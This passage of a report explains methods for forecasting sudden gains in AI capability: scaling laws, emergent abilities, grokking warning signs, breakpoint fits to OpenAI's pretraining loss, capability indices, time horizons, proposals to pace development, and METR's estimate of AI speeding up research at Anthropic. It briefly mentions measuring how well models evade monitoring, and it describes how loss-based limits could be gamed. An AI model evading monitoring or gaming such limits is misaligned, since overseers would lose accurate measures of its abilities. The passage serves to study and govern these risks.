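N is the number of adjustable numbers in the model (its parameters), D is the amount of training text, and L₀ is the loss that would remain at any scale. Researchers fit the other constants to past training runs. If x and y are both 0.3, making the model ten times larger halves the second term, and using ten times as much text halves the third. Doing both halves the removable part of the loss and takes a hundred times as much compute, because compute is proportional to N × D.

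The two most influential early studies disagreed about the constants. One, from 2020, implied that developers should enlarge their models much faster than their training data, so many early language models were trained on too little text. The other, from 2022, found that both should grow at the same rate.

Small experiments have a reputation for being unreliable, which Lourie and colleagues trace mainly to poor tuning. They fitted a scaling law to models with 4 million to 34 million parameters. When they tried only four combinations of training settings per model size, no law was visible. With 256 combinations, the law accurately predicted the loss of models with up to 268 million parameters, about eight times the size of the largest model in the fit. Small errors compound when researchers extrapolate further. A scaling law also describes a fixed way of training, so it can't be used to predict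 gains from better methods. Such methods may be why pretraining loss has fallen unusually fast in 2026.

### Emergent abilities and all-or-nothing scoring

Smoothly falling loss doesn't guarantee smooth progress on particular tasks. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't. They concluded that extrapolating from smaller models' results alone could not predict such an ability. Multi-digit arithmetic was a prominent example.

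*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argues that all-or-nothing scoring creates many of the apparent jumps in ability. Suppose a task has 20 steps, a model gets each step right with probability p, and the answer counts only if every step is right. If mistakes are independent, the model's score is p²⁰.

| Chance of getting each step right | Average number of steps right | Chance of a perfect answer |
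|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 14 | 0.08% |
| 0.8 | 16 | 1.2% |
| 0.9 | 18 | 12% |
| 0.95 | 19 | 36% |
| 0.99 | 19.8 | 82% |

If a question takes 20 steps, all of which must be right, and a model gets each step right with independent probability p, its average score is p^20. As p rises from 0.8 to 0.99, the average number of correct steps grows by about a quarter, but the average score grows about 70-fold. On a test with 100 such questions, a model with a p of 0.7 would usually score zero and seem to lack the ability.

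Schaeffer and colleagues used the GPT-3 family of models to test whether apparent jumps in ability come from how ability is measured. When they counted wrong digits instead of requiring a perfect answer, arithmetic improved smoothly with model size. When they kept the strict scoring but used many more questions, even the smallest models did better than chance. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks, they found that two all-or-nothing scores accounted for more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities.

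This makes jumps less mysterious but not necessarily easy to forecast. On a 20-step task, a forecaster who expects p, the chance of getting each step right, to be 0.95, give or take 0.02, can only say that the score will be between 23% and 54%. Real mistakes are also not independent. If a model fails every step in a fifth of its attempts and makes no mistakes in the others, p is 0.8 but the score is 80%, not the 1.2% expected if mistakes were independent.

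Some jumps remain even when the scoring is gradual. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) found that the probability models gave to the right answer on two exam-style benchmarks began to rise only once pretraining loss had fallen below a certain level. Zhao and colleagues found that repeated training runs split into successes and failures, and that the split remained when they scored each answer by the loss on its worst-predicted token. In *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025), several continuous measures changed abruptly at the same time. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of AI models, concludes that the choice of score explains some reported jumps but not all.

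A smooth score may also be the wrong thing to forecast. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) points out that people often care about the all-or-nothing result, such as whether a program works. It adds that researchers may find the smooth measure only after they have seen the jump, which is too late to forecast it.

### Predicting an ability before it appears

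Forecasts based on finer scoring reach furthest ahead when small models already have some of the ability. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) credit OpenAI with forecasting results at up to a thousand times the compute, but only for tasks where the small models already did better than chance.

Repeated sampling can also reveal a weak ability, because even a rare success becomes likely with enough attempts. Barez and colleagues describe a 2025 method that uses a small sample of queries to forecast rare harmful behaviour in a set up to a thousand times larger. The method helps a company judge the risk of releasing a model it already has, but doesn't predict what its next model will be able to do.

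Forecasters can also predict a future model's loss and use it to estimate the model's abilities. Lourie and colleagues rely on a 2025 finding that models trained on the same data have the same abilities when they have the same loss, even if their sizes and designs differ. But if an ability appears only at a loss that no model has reached, nobody yet knows where its threshold is.

Loss is often an unreliable predictor of task performance, even within the known range. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks and found that performance improved predictably as loss fell on only 18 of them (39%). On the others, performance was noisy, got worse, changed direction, jumped or showed no trend. The pattern can also depend on the experimental set-up. On one test of common sense, scores rose and fell in one study but followed a clean trend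 in another that differed in details such as the number of answer choices.

Snell and colleagues worked on the harder case, in which every available model is still guessing. They used fine-tuning, which is further training on examples of a particular task. Fine-tuning made the ability appear in weaker models, and more examples made it appear in weaker models still. They fitted this shift with the formula

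E = k(log M)^a + C,

where E is the pretraining loss at which the ability appears after fine-tuning on M examples, and k, a and C are constants. They then extended the curve back to the few examples that a user might include in a prompt, which gives the loss at which the ability should appear without fine-tuning.

The forecasts came from models with 3 billion parameters and were checked against models with 7 and 13 billion. On all four benchmarks, the forecast was within 0.1 nats of the true threshold. In a further test with weaker models, the method worked on a general-knowledge exam and a set of school mathematics problems using models trained with about a quarter of the compute needed to reach the threshold. On the other two benchmarks, it needed models trained with about half. If the compute in the largest training runs grew fourfold a year, the method would give between six months' and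 a year's notice.

Fine-tuning requires examples of the task, so it can't reveal an ability that nobody has thought to test. Snell and colleagues also warn that it may work less well for agents, which have to combine many skills. They forecast that larger versions of Meta's LLaMA 2 model would begin to solve difficult programming problems at about 325 billion parameters, but they had no model of that size to test the forecast.

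Researchers can avoid training new models by comparing existing ones from many developers. They estimate each model's general ability from correlations between benchmark scores, then relate that ability to compute. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) notes that training on test tasks can make performance look more predictable but also confounds comparisons over time. The paper estimates the highest performance that models with a given amount of compute can reach after further training, rather than the score of any particular model. A new training method could still raise that limit.

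### Grokking and internal warning signs

Sudden gains can also happen within a single training run. In grokking, a network learns its training examples almost perfectly but fails on new ones for a long time, then starts to get those right. Researchers often study it with clock arithmetic. On a clock with 97 hours, for example, 90 + 10 = 3. A network may memorise its training sums early on but need thousands more steps before it can do the others.

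Gradual progress inside the network precedes the jump in test scores. Barez and colleagues explain that researchers examined the inner workings of such networks and found a general method for doing the sums, based on trigonometry. The researchers measured this method in saved copies of the network and showed that it had been growing throughout the plateau, while the network still relied on memorised answers.

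The more obvious internal measures give little warning. The overall magnitude of a network's parameters often falls during grokking, but *ILDR* (2026) notes that this usually happens at or after the jump in ability.

*Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry* (Xu, 2026) proposes a measure that rises earlier. The measure compares the results of updating a copy of the model on two batches of training examples in each order. If the order makes no difference, the measure is zero. It rose before the jump in 11 of the 12 runs that grokked on a task of translating commands into actions, and in all 15 on a task of tracking nested brackets.

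In the slowest runs, the signal appeared with 90–97% of the wait for the jump remaining, so it showed that a jump was likely but gave little indication of when. Xu's fitted formula for the command task also fails for these runs. For a jump at step 115,000, it places the warning about 140,000 steps earlier, before training began.

Xu also tested whether the measure reflects a cause of the jump. Disturbances that increased the measure made grokking happen about 32% sooner on the command task and 50% sooner on the bracket task, but had no effect on clock arithmetic. Suppressing the related part of the updates delayed or prevented grokking on all three tasks. This is good evidence that the measure is connected to the mechanism, but only in networks with at most 1.5 million parameters.

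### Forecasts made in advance

Nearly all evidence for internal warning signs is retrospective, according to Barez and colleagues. Researchers find a mechanism in the finished model and then look for its beginnings in copies saved earlier in training. In *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, Howe (2026) instead set forecasting rules in advance and tested them on new training runs.

Howe trained 30 small language models that differed only in their random starting values. The models had to learn to continue a repeated sequence, for example by predicting C after A B C A B. Before a model can do this, it develops a component that looks back at the previous token. The ability appeared about 975 steps, or roughly 15% of the run, after that component reached a set strength. The best rule based on training loss ranked the runs just as accurately but gave only about 50 steps' notice.

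With the rule fixed, Howe forecast for each of 20 new runs a 300-step range in which the ability would appear. It appeared within the forecast range in all ten runs of a wider model and in nine of ten runs with a different artificial language.

To count false alarms, Howe also trained models that could not acquire the ability, for instance because their text contained no repetition. The rule gave no false alarms at first, but it gave one in each of the ten models trained on a language where looking back at the previous token was useful for another reason. These false alarms disappeared when the rule also required an early change in the model's behaviour.

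The fixed delay of 975 steps also did not hold when Howe changed the speed of training. Halving the size of each update, for example, more than doubled the delay. The proportion was steadier. The component typically appeared after 84% of the steps it took for the ability to appear, so if the component appears at step 5,000, the ability should follow at about step 5,950. This revised rule passed a further test on five new runs.

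These experiments are more like Fermi's than any other AI forecasting described so far. Researchers can measure the same quantity as often as they like, repeat a training run from different random starting values, or restart it from a saved copy with one thing changed. They can also prevent a model from gaining an ability and check whether the warning sign still appears, which nobody can do with an ocean current or the history of AI.

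Most of these advantages disappear for the largest models. Companies can't afford to repeat such training runs many times, and most abilities that matter for safety have no known precursor. Howe's forecasts also cover only one simple skill. Skill at AI research combines many abilities, and nobody has identified an internal component that reliably appears before it.

### The argument from primate brains

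A small change in design might also have large practical effects without a jump in the usual measures. *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?* bases this argument on the human brain, which is three or four times larger than a chimpanzee's.

The ratio of human to chimpanzee brain size is a poor guide to when AI will reach a threshold. According to the essay, OpenAI's models grew from 1.5 billion parameters in GPT-2 to perhaps 1.8 trillion in GPT-4 (an unofficial estimate). That equals more than five successive increases by the human–chimpanzee ratio in four years, and none of them started a self-sustaining acceleration. Language or science may have been the threshold for humans, but the essay notes that AI systems had some knowledge of both from the outset.

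A more useful version of the argument is that a system may work only when several abilities are all good enough. Suppose a research project needs six abilities, and an AI system has a 95% chance of being good enough at each of five but only a 10% chance at the sixth, perhaps long-term memory. If the chances are independent, the system completes about 8% of projects. Raising the sixth to 90% increases this to about 70%. A forecaster who knew the six abilities could watch the weakest one, but nobody has a complete list of the abilities AI research needs. The essay treats this ignorance as a reason to act early.

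### A simulated complexity threshold

Some researchers have proposed a threshold beyond which AI would become unstable instead of accelerating. *Over the Edge of Chaos?* (Susnjak, McIntosh and colleagues, 2024) simulates this idea. Each simulated AI system has between 2 and 20 benchmark scores, which start at random between 0 and 0.7 and tend to rise. The average score represents the system's complexity. Once the average passes 0.8, the program replaces steady improvement with large random changes in either direction.

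The researchers then built a detector that measures how quickly the spread of scores changes. It identified the transition within ten time steps in about 63% of new simulations with two benchmarks and 96% of those with twenty. It detects a transition only after it has happened. In the version published in 2026, Susnjak and colleagues also compared the detector with CUSUM and another established method, and found that different kinds of instability can be told apart.

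The simulation shows that a detector can find instability that the programmers put there. It provides no evidence that real AI systems have such a threshold, because its rules include one and Susnjak and colleagues chose the value of 0.8 arbitrarily. An average of benchmark scores is also a doubtful measure of complexity, since adding harder tests would lower it without any change in the model. Susnjak and colleagues acknowledge that treating abilities as separate agents oversimplifies how they interact. In 2024 they thought language models were more likely to plateau than to reach the threshold, but the models have kept improving rapidly since.

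## Looking for a change of pace in capability data

Researchers who suspect that AI progress has already accelerated can search past measurements of AI ability for a date when it sped up. Three widely used measures give different results for 2026. OpenAI's pretraining loss began to fall about seven times faster in February, while the Epoch Capabilities Index stayed on its earlier trend. METR's time horizons are inconclusive because its tasks are almost too easy for the best models.

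### Two slopes and a breakpoint

The simplest description of a change of pace is two straight lines that meet at a date τ, the breakpoint:

y = a + bt + c × max(0, t − τ).

The measure y rises by b a year before the date τ and by b + c a year after it. For a given τ, a researcher chooses the a, b and c that minimize the total squared gap between the lines and the data, then repeats this for many dates and keeps the date with the smallest total.

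Adding a breakpoint almost always shrinks that total, even if the pace never changed. A break just before the last data point, for example, lets the second line pass exactly through that point. The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) therefore includes a penalty for extra constants:

BIC = n log(S/n) + k log n.

Here n is the number of data points, S is the total squared gap and k is the number of constants in the fit. A lower BIC is better. A breakpoint adds two constants, so with 13 data points it has to cut S by about a third to lower the BIC. That requirement may be too lenient if the researcher has tried many breakpoint dates, because one of them could fit well by luck.

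Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compares eight curves, from a straight line to a hyperbola, by how well they predict data not used to fit them, which is harder than matching the data that was. It fits each curve to the early AI models, predicts the next six months, adds one more model and repeats the process. It then drops observations one at a time to check whether the same curve still predicts best.

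Even when a break is real, the new slope is uncertain at first. If models come out at a steady pace, a slope estimated from nine months of data is eight times as uncertain as one estimated from three years. And because both lines are straight, the fit can show that progress sped up once, but not that it keeps speeding up, which is what a feedback loop above its threshold would cause.

The choice of models also affects the result. Many analyses keep only models that beat every earlier one and date them by their release, which the company controls. Suppose a company improves its models at a constant pace but goes from one release a year to one every two months. Its best public model will then be one month behind its internal progress on average, instead of six, so the public record gains five months of progress from the timing alone. Epoch AI prepared its data in four ways to check for such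 effects, and its main conclusions held in all four.

### Pretraining loss

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published *Perplexity and Intelligence*, which gives the pretraining loss of 13 models going back to GPT-3.5. Companies rarely release such figures. OpenAI measured every model on the same sample of its own code, which it had kept out of the training data.

The next table gives some of the values, mostly from the list in overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). The last column converts each loss into the probability that the model typically gave to the correct next token.

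| Model | Loss | Typical probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 42% |
| Model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics | 0.76 | 47% |
| Range in which Pachocki expects further transformative abilities | 0.68–0.70 | 50–51% |

Two days later, in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two lines to these data for METR and put the breakpoint in February 2026. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year before then and 0.156 a year afterwards. Going from 0.76 to 0.69 would take about five months at the faster rate and more than three years at the slower one.

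Scaling laws make the change more surprising. If compute grows by the same factor every year and methods stay the same, each year's fall in loss should be smaller than the last. So either compute grew unusually fast or training methods improved. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, asks for a chart of the same losses against training compute, which would help to tell these explanations apart.

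The size of the speed-up is uncertain. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that METR's estimates range from four to ten times, depending on how it fits the trend. Much of the contrast also comes from an unusually slow period before the break. Loss fell by 0.08 between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 alone, about as much as METR's first trend line gives for the whole period up to February 2026. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that there was then little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later.

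*gw's Shortform*, by the LessWrong user gw (2026), proposes an explanation for both the slow period and the break. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. Its president, Greg Brockman, described a model known as Spud, from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this account, OpenAI fixed its training problems, applied its accumulated research, and then used surplus compute to train larger models in quick succession. gw calls this the hypothesis to beat, but doesn't claim that it is definitely true.

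If gw is right, the fast decline is temporary catch-up, and the average over the whole period is a better guide to the future. Assuming the model at 0.76 dates from about September 2026, loss has fallen by about 0.043 a year since GPT-4. That is twice METR's slower rate but a little over a quarter of the faster one.

Anthropic's loss curve provides a partial check. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, by the company's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), published it on 4 December. The two companies use different test data, so only the shapes of their curves are comparable. According to Techkoll, METR thinks Anthropic's loss also fell faster in 2026, but the change is less clear, partly because its loss had already been falling while OpenAI's was fairly flat. This earlier difference supports gw's account of why the break at OpenAI looks so sharp. The faster fall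 at Anthropic suggests that a backlog at OpenAI is not the whole explanation.

Part of the break could be a measurement artefact, as Ord has suggested. Mowshowitz doubts this but notes that OpenAI's test sample is small. OpenAI also changed how it divides text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and may not have corrected for it. Suppose a model's total loss on a passage is 225 nats. If the passage has 250 tokens, the loss is 0.90 per token, but if the same passage has only 225 longer tokens, it is 1.00. A switch to longer tokens could therefore have hidden progress and made the early trend look too flat. The sample is also entirely code, so training on more code could lower the loss without making a model better at predicting other text.

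### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Pretraining loss leaves out everything a model learns later. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) covers finished models, and combines many benchmarks because no single one is suitable for both the weakest and the strongest. Such indices estimate the ability of each model and the difficulty of each test together. In a similar index that Epoch AI built from mathematics questions, the chance of a correct answer is

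p = 1/(1 + e^(−a(θ − b))),

where θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty and a is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. If a is 1, a model has a 50% chance when its ability equals the difficulty, 73% when it is one unit higher and 88% when it is two units higher. Epoch AI then rescaled the results to match the ECI, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

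In April 2026 Epoch AI found strong evidence that the ECI had started rising faster, and linked this to the arrival in 2024 of reasoning models, which write out a long chain of steps before they answer. A separate line for reasoning models, which started higher and rose two to three times as fast, fit the data best. Several smoothly accelerating curves also fit well, so the data don't establish a precise growth rate.

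Time horizons and the mathematics index showed the same change, but an index based on WeirdML, a set of machine-learning tasks, did not. WeirdML gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and its data include only about a year of models from before the change. The three measures that showed faster progress mostly test programming and mathematics, where computers can check the answers and companies can easily train models to improve. Progress on other tasks may not have accelerated as much.

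A break in the industry's best scores may come from a single company. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024) splits the ECI by company and finds that the 2024 break was an acceleration at OpenAI, which then led the field for a while. Anthropic's models showed no break until late 2025. Each company's slope roughly doubled once, so the two breaks do not amount to a fourfold speedup across the industry.

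The fit also depends on which of a company's models are included. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's chart of Anthropic's internal version of the index with several selections of models. One description that fitted quite well was a one-off jump when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models, followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before.

OpenAI's loss shows a break in early 2026, but the ECI does not. Neither does METR's index, the MCI, from *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). This is puzzling, since a model that predicts text much better should also do better on tests.

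METR researchers proposed an explanation in a short note on 5 December, which Techkoll summarises. Models differ in how well they predict each token and in how much they gain from writing many tokens before answering. Models can write at length on both indices, so their scores can rise even if pretraining loss hardly changes. The balance between these two sources of progress has shifted at OpenAI.

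Suppose better use of long answers adds 12 points to an index in one year and better prediction adds 3, and the next year they add 5 and 10. The index rises by 15 points both years, even though progress in prediction has more than tripled. METR presents its explanation as a hypothesis, in a type of note that gets less review than its reports. One way to test it would be to give all models the same limit on output tokens and see whether a break appears.

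### Time horizons

METR estimates time horizons from about 230 tasks, mostly in software. It records how often an AI system completes each task and fits the formula

p = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β),

where p is the chance of success, t is the time a skilled person needs, h is the 50% time horizon and β is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If β is 0.6, a system with a 12-hour horizon has an 80% chance of success on tasks of about 1.2 hours.

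When METR introduced the measure in March 2025, the horizon of the best models had been doubling about every seven months since 2019. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) revised the estimates using a larger set of tasks.

| Models released | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks | Growth per year, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 6.9-fold |
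| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17-fold |

The new figure since 2019 still uses the old tasks for the earliest models. Both sets of tasks show faster growth in recent years. But replacing some of the tasks shortened the estimated doubling time since 2023 by a fifth, with no change in the models. The new tasks lowered the estimate for one version of GPT-4 by 57% and raised the estimate for GPT-5 by 55%.

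Errors in the human times matter less for the trend. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for failed human attempts and for tasks that few or no people had completed, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. A systematic error in the human times could still move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way, but an error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor leaves the doubling time unchanged. The doubling time could change if METR had used more skilled people for the harder tasks, which the analysis could not rule out.

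Equal percentage gains in the horizon may also differ in difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks that take people 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI, while longer tasks get steadily harder. Extending the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

This makes the recent acceleration more impressive. The best horizon grew from about 3.5 minutes with GPT-4 in March 2023 to an hour with Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, doubling roughly every 174 days, with much of that growth in the easy range. It then reached 12 hours with Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, doubling about every 97 days in the harder range.

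The 12-hour figure is very uncertain, however. METR (2026) reviewed its methods and found that leaving out the publicly available tasks reduced the figure to about seven hours. When METR separately changed the data so that Opus 4.6 succeeded at every task shorter than 15 minutes, the model's estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered results were better. This happened because occasional failures on easy tasks flatten the fitted curve, and a flatter curve predicts more success on very long tasks.

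Such problems get worse for the longest tasks. The task set has none longer than 30 hours, and METR had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more. In May 2026, METR added a warning to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable, along with a result for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. The measure became unreliable within months of the break in OpenAI's loss, just when researchers needed it to check whether abilities had sped up too.

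A time horizon also describes only one kind of work. In a note on the measure's limitations, METR (2026) reports that horizons are similar for mathematics but 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that require looking at a computer screen.

### How the choice of scale changes the answer

The same progress can look steady on one scale and accelerating on another. In chess, a gain of 400 Elo points multiplies the odds of winning by ten, so a program that gains a steady 50 points a year raises its odds against a fixed opponent by a third every year. In the formula behind capability indices, each extra unit of ability likewise multiplies the odds of answering a given question correctly by the same factor, so a straight line on the index means exponential growth in those odds.

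Nobody knows the lowest pretraining loss a model could reach. Loss fell by 0.15 between GPT-4 and the model at 0.76, which is a quarter of the loss that models better than GPT-4 could eliminate if the floor is 0.3, and almost half if it is 0.6. The same fall represents more progress the closer loss gets to its floor, so a straight line on OpenAI's chart could hide accelerating progress.

A time horizon becomes infinite when accuracy merely reaches 100%, as Ord pointed out in August 2026. Suppose an AI system has the same chance of getting through each hour of a task without a fatal mistake, and that this chance rises by two percentage points a year.

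| Year | Chance of getting through each hour | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 6.6 hours |
| 1 | 92% | 8.3 hours |
| 2 | 94% | 11 hours |
| 3 | 96% | 17 hours |
| 4 | 98% | 34 hours |
| 5 | 100% | infinite |

Accuracy improves linearly, but the horizon has a finite-time singularity in year 5. A forecaster who saw only the last column might conclude that AI was accelerating its own progress. Researchers therefore need a reason to think their scale reflects how much AI contributes to research, since only that contribution strengthens the feedback loop.

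### Using the measures to pace development

Pachocki published OpenAI's pretraining losses as part of a proposal to slow AI development when necessary. Companies would agree on common limits, based on loss and other measurements. They would not cross a limit until they had reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour.

Loss is attractive for this purpose because it is a single number that remains informative after models have mastered most benchmarks. But Pachocki acknowledged several difficulties, which *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) lists: losses are hard to compare between companies, don't correspond to particular dangerous abilities, miss progress after pretraining, and have an unknown floor. Larsen and colleagues think an outside body could fairly easily make losses comparable by testing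 every company's models on the same data.

Kaplan supports sharing loss data but objects to using loss alone as a limit, mainly because it doesn't capture gains from reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models practise tasks and learn from the results. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports his comparison, which used OpenAI's losses and scores on Anthropic's version of the ECI.

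| Model | Pretraining loss | Index score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

The first three models have almost the same loss but very different scores. A limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 while allowing the more capable o3. Kaplan concludes that loss tends to give a lower bound on a model's abilities but no upper bound.

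He also argues that companies could change their loss by adjusting the training data or the format of the test, according to oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026). A limit on pretraining would also encourage them to rely more on reinforcement learning, which may be more dangerous. In an extreme example from Larsen and colleagues, a developer could game the limit by training a model never to produce the letter Z. The model's loss on ordinary text would be infinite, but it could still be extremely capable. Auditors would easily notice that trick but might miss subtler ones.

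Progress could also build up under a limit, because companies would have a reason to keep looking for better training methods and could apply them all once the limit rose. Larsen and colleagues still favour the proposal, because the delay would allow more time and companies might raise the limits only gradually. They would prefer to restrict the search for better methods as well. If gw is right about OpenAI, the company's fast progress in 2026 shows how quickly loss can fall when a company applies a backlog of research.

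Kaplan proposes tracking how capable finished models are (for example, with the ECI), how well they can evade monitoring, and how much they speed up AI research. External auditors working inside the companies would check the figures. Lorica (2026) also argues in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that AI's share of development work and progress in monitoring deserve at least as much attention as the usual performance measures. None of these measures has an agreed value at which companies should stop. The ECI did not register the break in OpenAI's loss, so the choice of measure could decide whether a limit takes effect.

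Faisal links Kaplan's approach to a proposal by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that limits the feedback loop more directly. After training a model that advances the frontier, companies would wait a set number of days before using it for AI research. If this wait applied to all the feedback, growth could not reach a singularity, according to the earlier result on fixed delays. Growth could still accelerate, however, and a wait of a few days would barely slow a loop in which training takes months.

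## Measuring how much AI speeds up AI research

Capability data can show that AI is improving faster, but not whether AI is the cause. Finding that out requires measuring how research gets done inside an AI company. METR did this at Anthropic in 2026 and estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before, probably mostly because of AI. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR considered strongest, so outsiders can check only part of the argument.

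### What to measure

Measuring how research gets done can give an earlier warning than measuring finished models. Suppose a company gives its staff a better coding agent in January. They may write more code that week and run more experiments in February. A training method they discover in March might go into a model that finishes training in June and comes out in July. dprkay guesses that better pretraining methods take three to six months to show up in capability scores. Fermi got a similar early warning by measuring how strongly the pile multiplied neutrons before it could sustain a reaction.

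A forecaster would want to know how much of the research AI does, how much faster it makes each task, what still slows the work down, and how much faster overall progress becomes. Companies publish the most about the first two, but those two alone are a poor guide to overall progress.

If research needs all its tasks in fixed proportions, and AI does its share without taking up human time, the share of work AI does determines how much it speeds up research. At 26%, the figure Anthropic reported for August, the same people can complete 1/0.74, or about 1.35, times as much research. At 90% they can complete ten times as much, and at 95% twenty times. Small errors in measuring the share therefore have little effect on the estimated speedup at first, but a large effect near full automation.

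The speed-up on a single task can also overstate how much labour AI saves. In April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one kind of error at Anthropic a thousandfold. The engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years. But Anthropic gives this as an example of work that nobody would otherwise have done, so it did not save the company four years of labour.

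### Why eight times as much code is not eight times the progress

In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's engineers merged eight times as much code per person per day as in 2021–2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, worked out what the figure might mean for research.

Kwa assumes that researchers spent half their time coding before AI, and that AI does not help with the other half. In the simplest model, a researcher's output is

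output = code^0.5 × other work^0.5.

Eight times as much code then gives 8^0.5, or about 2.8, times as much research per person. But research also needs compute for experiments. Kwa uses a formula from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which the pace of progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. With the same compute, 2.8 times as much labour makes progress only about 1.8 times as fast.

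The code may also be longer than necessary. In an early-2025 trial by METR, developers wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines when they could use AI. The second column of the table divides the eightfold increase by 1.83, Kwa's rough middle value. The third column works backwards from a doubling of the overall pace.

| Multiple of the level before AI | Code at face value | Allowing for longer code | Needed to double the pace |
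|---|---|---|---|
| Code per person | 8 | 4.4 | 12.4 |
| Research labour per person | 2.8 | 2.1 | 3.5 |
| Overall pace with the same chips | 1.8 | 1.5 | 2 |

The estimated increase in research labour depends little on how well extra code can substitute for other research work. If code is a poor substitute, coding must have become about 23 times faster and now takes up only 17% of researchers' time. If it is a good substitute, coding is less than five times faster and takes up 83% of their time. Research labour rises between 2.75-fold and 2.91-fold in both cases. It is impossible, however, that every piece of code needs a fixed amount of other work. Even with infinitely fast coding, researchers could then only double the other work, which used to take half their time, so they could use only twice as much code, less than in either case above.

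Other errors could be larger. Researchers may write tools they barely need because writing them is now easy, or code more because they enjoy it. A reader of Kwa's analysis described testing more product ideas but finding good ones about as often as before. But AI probably helps with more than code. If it made researchers 1.3 times as productive in the other half of their work, labour would rise 3.2-fold instead of 2.8-fold. Kwa's central estimate is a 2.5-fold rise, which would make overall progress about 1.7 times as fast. Some of Kwa's colleagues at METR disagree with the assumptions.

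### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's November assessment used data on how Anthropic works and on how quickly its models improve. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR staff, equivalent to two and a half full-time people, worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for analysing the data.

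The data covered models that Anthropic had not released. For each one, METR could use the date when most employees gained access, which shows when the model could have started to speed up research. METR neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026).

The main estimate uses Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (the AECI). *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* describes how the AECI combines about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, with Epoch AI's public data. Few results connect the internal and public sets, so scores on the two indices are not directly comparable. The measure of acceleration is the slope after the breakpoint divided by the slope before it.

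METR compared the period since October 2025 with the period from March 2024 to October 2025.

| Estimate | Later pace ÷ earlier pace | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Main fit to the AECI | 1.9 | 1.5–2.8 (95% interval) |
| Other ways of analysing the same data | – | 1.1–2.9 |
| Fit including models from all developers | 1.4 | – |
| METR's overall judgement | about 2 | 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

A ratio of 1.9 means that Anthropic made roughly as much progress in the past year as it would have made in two years at the old pace. The 95% interval includes noise in the scores but not uncertainty about the method of analysis, which is why the range across methods reaches much lower.

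METR offers two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's older models may have been better than their scores suggest, which would make the later rise look too steep. Alternatively, other developers may tune their models more closely to benchmarks, which would make Anthropic's record more reliable. If 1.4 is correct, the past year contained less than a year and a half of progress at the old pace.

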